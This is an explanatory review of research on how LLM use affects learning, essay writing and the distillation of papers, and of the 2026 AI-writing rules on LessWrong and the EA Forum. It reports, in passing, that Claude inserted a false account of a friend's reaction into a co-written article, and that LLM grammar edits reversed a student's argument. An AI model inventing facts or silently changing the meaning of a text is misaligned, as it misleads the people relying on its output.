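The effect size stayed the same although the gap shrank, because scores varied less on the longer test. About a third of the students who could use AI didn't, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it was 0.40 on the first test. Some of the gain on the first test may not be learning, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the test. The researchers estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of that gain.

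The essay results are less certain. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI saw little difference between the groups' first essays, although Contractor and Reyes had reported in a draft four months earlier that graders rated the AI group's first essays higher. In the second essays, which everybody wrote unaided, the AI group did better on style and relevance to the question, but the gain in overall quality could easily have been due to chance.

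Both groups wrote essays, so the trial doesn't test whether writing helps people learn, but it suggests that some of the time people spend writing would be better spent on something else. The AI group spent 12% less time drafting, editing and taking notes and 10% more time reading and searching, and learned more. The two groups rated their own knowledge almost identically after the session, which suggests that the LLM's smooth explanations didn't make students overconfident.

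Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to separate students who worked with ChatGPT, mostly by having it explain things, from students who had it do the work for them. The table gives each group's effect sizes compared with students who had no AI.

| How students used ChatGPT | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It worked with them (49% of users) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
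| It did the work for them (32% of users) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later. This fits the common-sense view that students learn more from having something explained than from having it written for them. However, the students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested to begin with. The groups were also small, with roughly 35 and 23 students. Even the students who had ChatGPT do the work showed no sign of having learned less than students without AI.

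The paper also compares its results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and the average effect is 0.18. Gains often came from AI that acted as a coach, and losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner. For example, high-school pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems, but then scored 0.19 lower than other pupils on an exam without it.

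Nobody seems to have run a trial like this with researchers. The closest one Contractor and Reyes cite is Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant scored substantially worse on a later test without one. There is also informal testimony from graduate students in *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026), which examined 54 Reddit discussions. Commenters repeatedly warned that people who hand debugging, reading or source-checking to an LLM get the result without learning the skill. They also thought this leaves people less able to check the LLM's output next time.

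### Two weeks and a surprise test

A Brazilian trial found that ChatGPT made students learn less. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI for a small group of classmates. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, and the others could use notes, textbooks, articles and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, 85 of the students took a surprise multiple-choice test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68.

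Study time probably explains much of the conflict with the Middlebury result. At Middlebury, everyone had the same 35 minutes and used nearly all of them. The Brazilian students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the rest. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 percentage points to 6.5, though the adjustment is rough because students who choose to study longer differ in other ways. Contractor and Reyes warn that their own result is about learning per minute, and that people who use AI to finish sooner, as someone distilling a paper at home could, may learn less overall.

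Barcaui's trial has other weaknesses. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but there was no test right after the talks, so that group may have learned less in the first place.

### Essays that people couldn't quote

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study that attracted far more press coverage. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while scalp electrodes measured their brain activity. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. Only 18 completed a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

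The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, and their recordings showed the weakest links between activity in different brain regions. In the early sessions, 83% of them couldn't recall a sentence from an essay they had just produced, according to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026). Kosmyna and colleagues call this effect "cognitive debt", a term that suggests the effect lasts after people stop using the tool.

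Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think these conclusions go too far. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, though the usual standard is 80%. Weaker links between brain regions could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Reciting a sentence is also a poor test of understanding, especially when ChatGPT may have chosen the words. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the answers.

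The evidence for lasting harm is the weakest because it depends on the fourth session. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper contradicts itself about that session, reporting in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, and in another that they did so less accurately. The study does make it plausible that people remember little of a text an LLM wrote for them. That matters to anyone hoping to learn a paper by distilling it, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT damages people's thinking.

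### What people hand over to the LLM

*Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is enough for learners to limit how much they use an LLM. The researchers asked 97 university students to read two academic texts with opposing views and write an essay combining them, a task quite close to distillation. The students could use a chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers grouped the students by what they asked the chatbot for and whether they directed the work themselves. Asking "What does the assumption mean in text A?" counted as directing the work, while "Write me a 300-word synthesis" did not.

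| What the student mostly did | Students | Average number of prompts | Prompts that directed the work | Share of the essay the student wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed over the whole task | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Had the chatbot summarise the texts and find facts | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Told the chatbot how to structure and draft the essay | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| Asked what words and ideas meant | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
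| Didn't use the chatbot | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

The students who told the chatbot how to structure the essay wrote only a quarter of it themselves, yet they directed far more of the work than the students who handed over the whole task, who wrote 61% of their essays. So the share of AI-written sentences in a text is a poor guide to how much thinking its author did. However, Poquet and colleagues also counted "Move last paragraph to the beginning" as directing the work, and that instruction doesn't take much thought. They didn't test what the students learned.

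*Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with 24 students. Eight had no access to an LLM, eight could send it three prompts and get short replies, and eight had unlimited access. Essay quality was about the same in all three groups. Students with three prompts used more of them for major revisions, while those with unlimited access asked more often for small wording changes. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, that difference could easily be luck, and students can feel that an essay is their own without understanding it.

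In larger trials too, people's writing can improve without their understanding improving. *Four Types of LLM Reliance* describes a randomised experiment in which 117 people got help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist, or worked without help. The ChatGPT group got the highest essay scores but showed no matching gain in knowledge or in transfer to a new task. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) discusses another experiment, in which people wrote gardening advice using either an LLM or a search engine. The LLM users spent less time on it, wrote sparser advice and said they had learned less deeply.

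Most of these trials used models more than a year old. Newer models explain things better, which should help people who ask for explanations. They also write better, so people have less reason to do the work themselves.

### Does clear prose still show clear thinking?

In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, the editor Justis Mills (2026) argues that readers should treat human prose as evidence of thought. People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess until they sort out the idea, so readers can expect clear prose to have a worked-out thought behind it. LLMs break this link because they write clearly about vague ideas too. Mills adds that if someone asks an LLM to find holes in a muddled argument, it will make up some objections, and the author will hedge against them. The resulting text has sources and caveats but no carefully considered central idea.

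In the earlier example of a beginner with 100 ideas, half of them muddled, only 20% of the clean drafts contained a muddled idea. If an LLM makes all 100 drafts clean, that figure rises to 50%, and a clean draft no longer gives readers any evidence that the idea is clear. The beginner also loses the warning that a messy draft provided.

Mills was tempted to use an LLM that same week, while revising the abstract of an academic paper to satisfy its reviewers. Mills asked Claude for a new version, and it looked good. Mills rewrote the abstract from scratch anyway, and noticed that Claude's version had included unnecessary details and emphasised unimportant points. These problems hadn't been obvious from skimming it. Claude then made two small criticisms of Mills's new abstract, and Mills accepted one.

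This is one editor's experience, and Mills already disliked AI prose, but the account is specific and makes sense. Writing an abstract forces someone to choose what to emphasise, a choice that a reader of a finished abstract can accept without noticing. The account also suggests that distillers could compromise by writing their own version first and then comparing it with an LLM's.

#### Stafiniak's reply

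Stafiniak (2026) answered Mills in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, an article written with Claude and credited to both Stafiniak and Claude. Stafiniak argues that thinking and writing sentences are separate activities, which people combined only because they had no alternative. Stafiniak also argues that prose was never a reliable sign of thought, since academic philosophy contains both muddled ideas in elegant prose and original ideas in nearly unreadable prose. The blog's articles, Stafiniak says, would have stayed in notebooks without AI help, because a writer with a full-time job doesn't have time to turn notes into publishable prose.

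That is a reasonable defence of publishing for readers' benefit, but someone who distils a paper to understand it gains little just from having the text. They might still learn a lot from the hours of conversation Stafiniak describes, as the Middlebury students who asked for explanations seem to have done.

Stafiniak acknowledges that some of the arguments, examples and citations come from Claude, and keeps them because they are interesting, not because they match a view already held. A distiller who worked this way could attribute an argument to a paper that doesn't contain it. Stafiniak also thinks the main danger has shifted from clear prose about a vague idea to a coherent case, which current models can build with supporting arguments and citations, that drifts towards what the user would like to be true.

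The article contains a false statement that reads well. Near the end, Claude wrote that a friend had challenged the two of them after reading a draft, and Stafiniak added a bracketed note saying that the friend hadn't seen the article. Stafiniak could easily catch this mistake because it was about Stafiniak's own life, but a beginner would have more trouble catching an equally smooth mistake about somebody else's theorem.

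#### Dictating a draft

With Neel Nanda's method, the writer does more of the work. In a comment on LessWrong, he says he often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Google's model Gemini, along with samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice. He then edits the output until he is happy with it. Most of the phrasing is his own, and he says he would cut anything the model added that misrepresented him.

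Nanda still has to decide what he thinks and say it in some order. Baaijen and Galbraith found that writers' understanding grew when they produced sentences spontaneously, so dictation may keep some of what makes writing useful. But Nanda is an experienced researcher explaining things he mostly knows. Another commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series written by a similar method and at first saw no problem with the results. The commenter then reread the cleaned-up transcripts, found them basically useless, and started rewriting everything by hand. The commenter mostly blamed the dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough to explain complicated concepts. They hadn't noticed this while speaking.

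### What the forums now require

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people publish many of the field's distillations, both changed their rules on AI-assisted writing in 2026. Before that, LessWrong told established users to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text, to include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. It didn't allow first-time writers to use any AI-written text. The moderators admit they enforced the old rule very inconsistently on established users.

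Under the rule from March 2026, authors must put "LLM output" in a labelled block that names the model. The term covers text that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards, and text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. Light editing by an LLM is fine, and so is using one to find facts or develop arguments, as long as the author writes the words. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores too high on its AI detector, and it now does this for established users too.

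The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. They want to avoid cases where a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author looks again and finds that they aren't. They also think LLM editing often changes a text's meaning in ways the author overlooks.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the second point. The study had three LLMs revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the comments that human experts had given the students. The LLMs changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, even when they were told only to correct the grammar. One student had argued that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America wasn't ready for these cars. A grammar edit changed this to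 say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". A change like that in a distillation could reverse a paper's finding.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an LLM. Heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to write an essay that took neither side. But people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

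Nanda objected that the LessWrong rule would make him label several popular posts as AI-written, and that readers would take the label as a reason to skip them. The moderators replied that they hadn't had dictation in mind and that his posts were fine. All four posts he listed scored zero on their detector. When he suggested that authors could just declare that they stood by every word, one moderator answered that people, including many respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do.

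The Effective Altruism Forum began by requiring authors to say at the top of a post if an LLM had written much of it. Tremlett and Francis (2026) announced the rule in May in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, explaining that they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. A ban would have shut out writers who find LLMs very helpful for getting their ideas across, and relying on readers' votes would have wasted readers' time.

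The disclosure rule lasted less than two months. Some people disclosed when they had no need to, while others posted low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had substantially edited it. Since 3 July, the forum has run each new post through Pangram, an AI detector, and labelled it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or left it unlabelled. Authors can dispute a label. Neither forum appears to have changed its rule since.

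Both rules are mainly about who chose the words. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that one person can adopt an AI's mistaken research or reasoning and write it up in their own words, while another can check every step carefully and let an AI draft the post. The detector would flag only the second person's post. Another commenter replied that votes can deal with bad arguments, but that readers can't tell from the outside whose words they are reading, and he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person. That is a good reason for a forum to have labels, but it doesn't make an unlabelled post good evidence that its author understands the subject.

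### What a good distillation now shows

This is a problem for contests and courses that use distillations to judge people. The 2022 contest gave marks for depth of understanding and for clarity, and an LLM can now write text that shows both. In a hypothetical example, 100 people each submit a distillation, and half of them understand the paper they chose. Before LLMs, perhaps 40 of the 50 who understood their paper would have written a good distillation, along with 10 of the 50 who didn't, so 80% of the good distillations would have come from people who understood the paper. If LLMs raise those numbers to 48 and 40, the share falls to 55%, barely above the 50% expected from picking people at random.

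Questioning the author could restore much of the lost information. Suppose a short interview passes 90% of the people who understand the paper and 10% of those who don't. Of the 88 people with good distillations, about 47 would pass, and more than 90% of those would understand the paper. The interviewer would need to ask about cases the text doesn't cover. For example, they could ask someone who had distilled the coin experiment what the model would do if the wall at the end of the level became passable, or what result would have shown that it was pursuing coins after all.

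Interviewing entrants would take a manageable amount of time. If two judges had spent 20 minutes with each of the 48 entrants in 2022, the interviews would have taken 32 hours of their combined time, on top of the 130 to 150 hours spent running the contest. Interviewing a shortlist of 20 would have taken about 13 hours. Programmes that choose people by writing samples, as Inkhaven largely did, could interview their finalists in the same way.

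Interviews favour people who think quickly aloud and speak fluent English, and a candidate on a video call could have an LLM open in another window. A supervised writing task would avoid some of these problems. Organisers could ask participants to come back a week later and explain the same paper to a different reader, without AI or notes. The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT do the work lost their whole advantage in essay quality under roughly these conditions.
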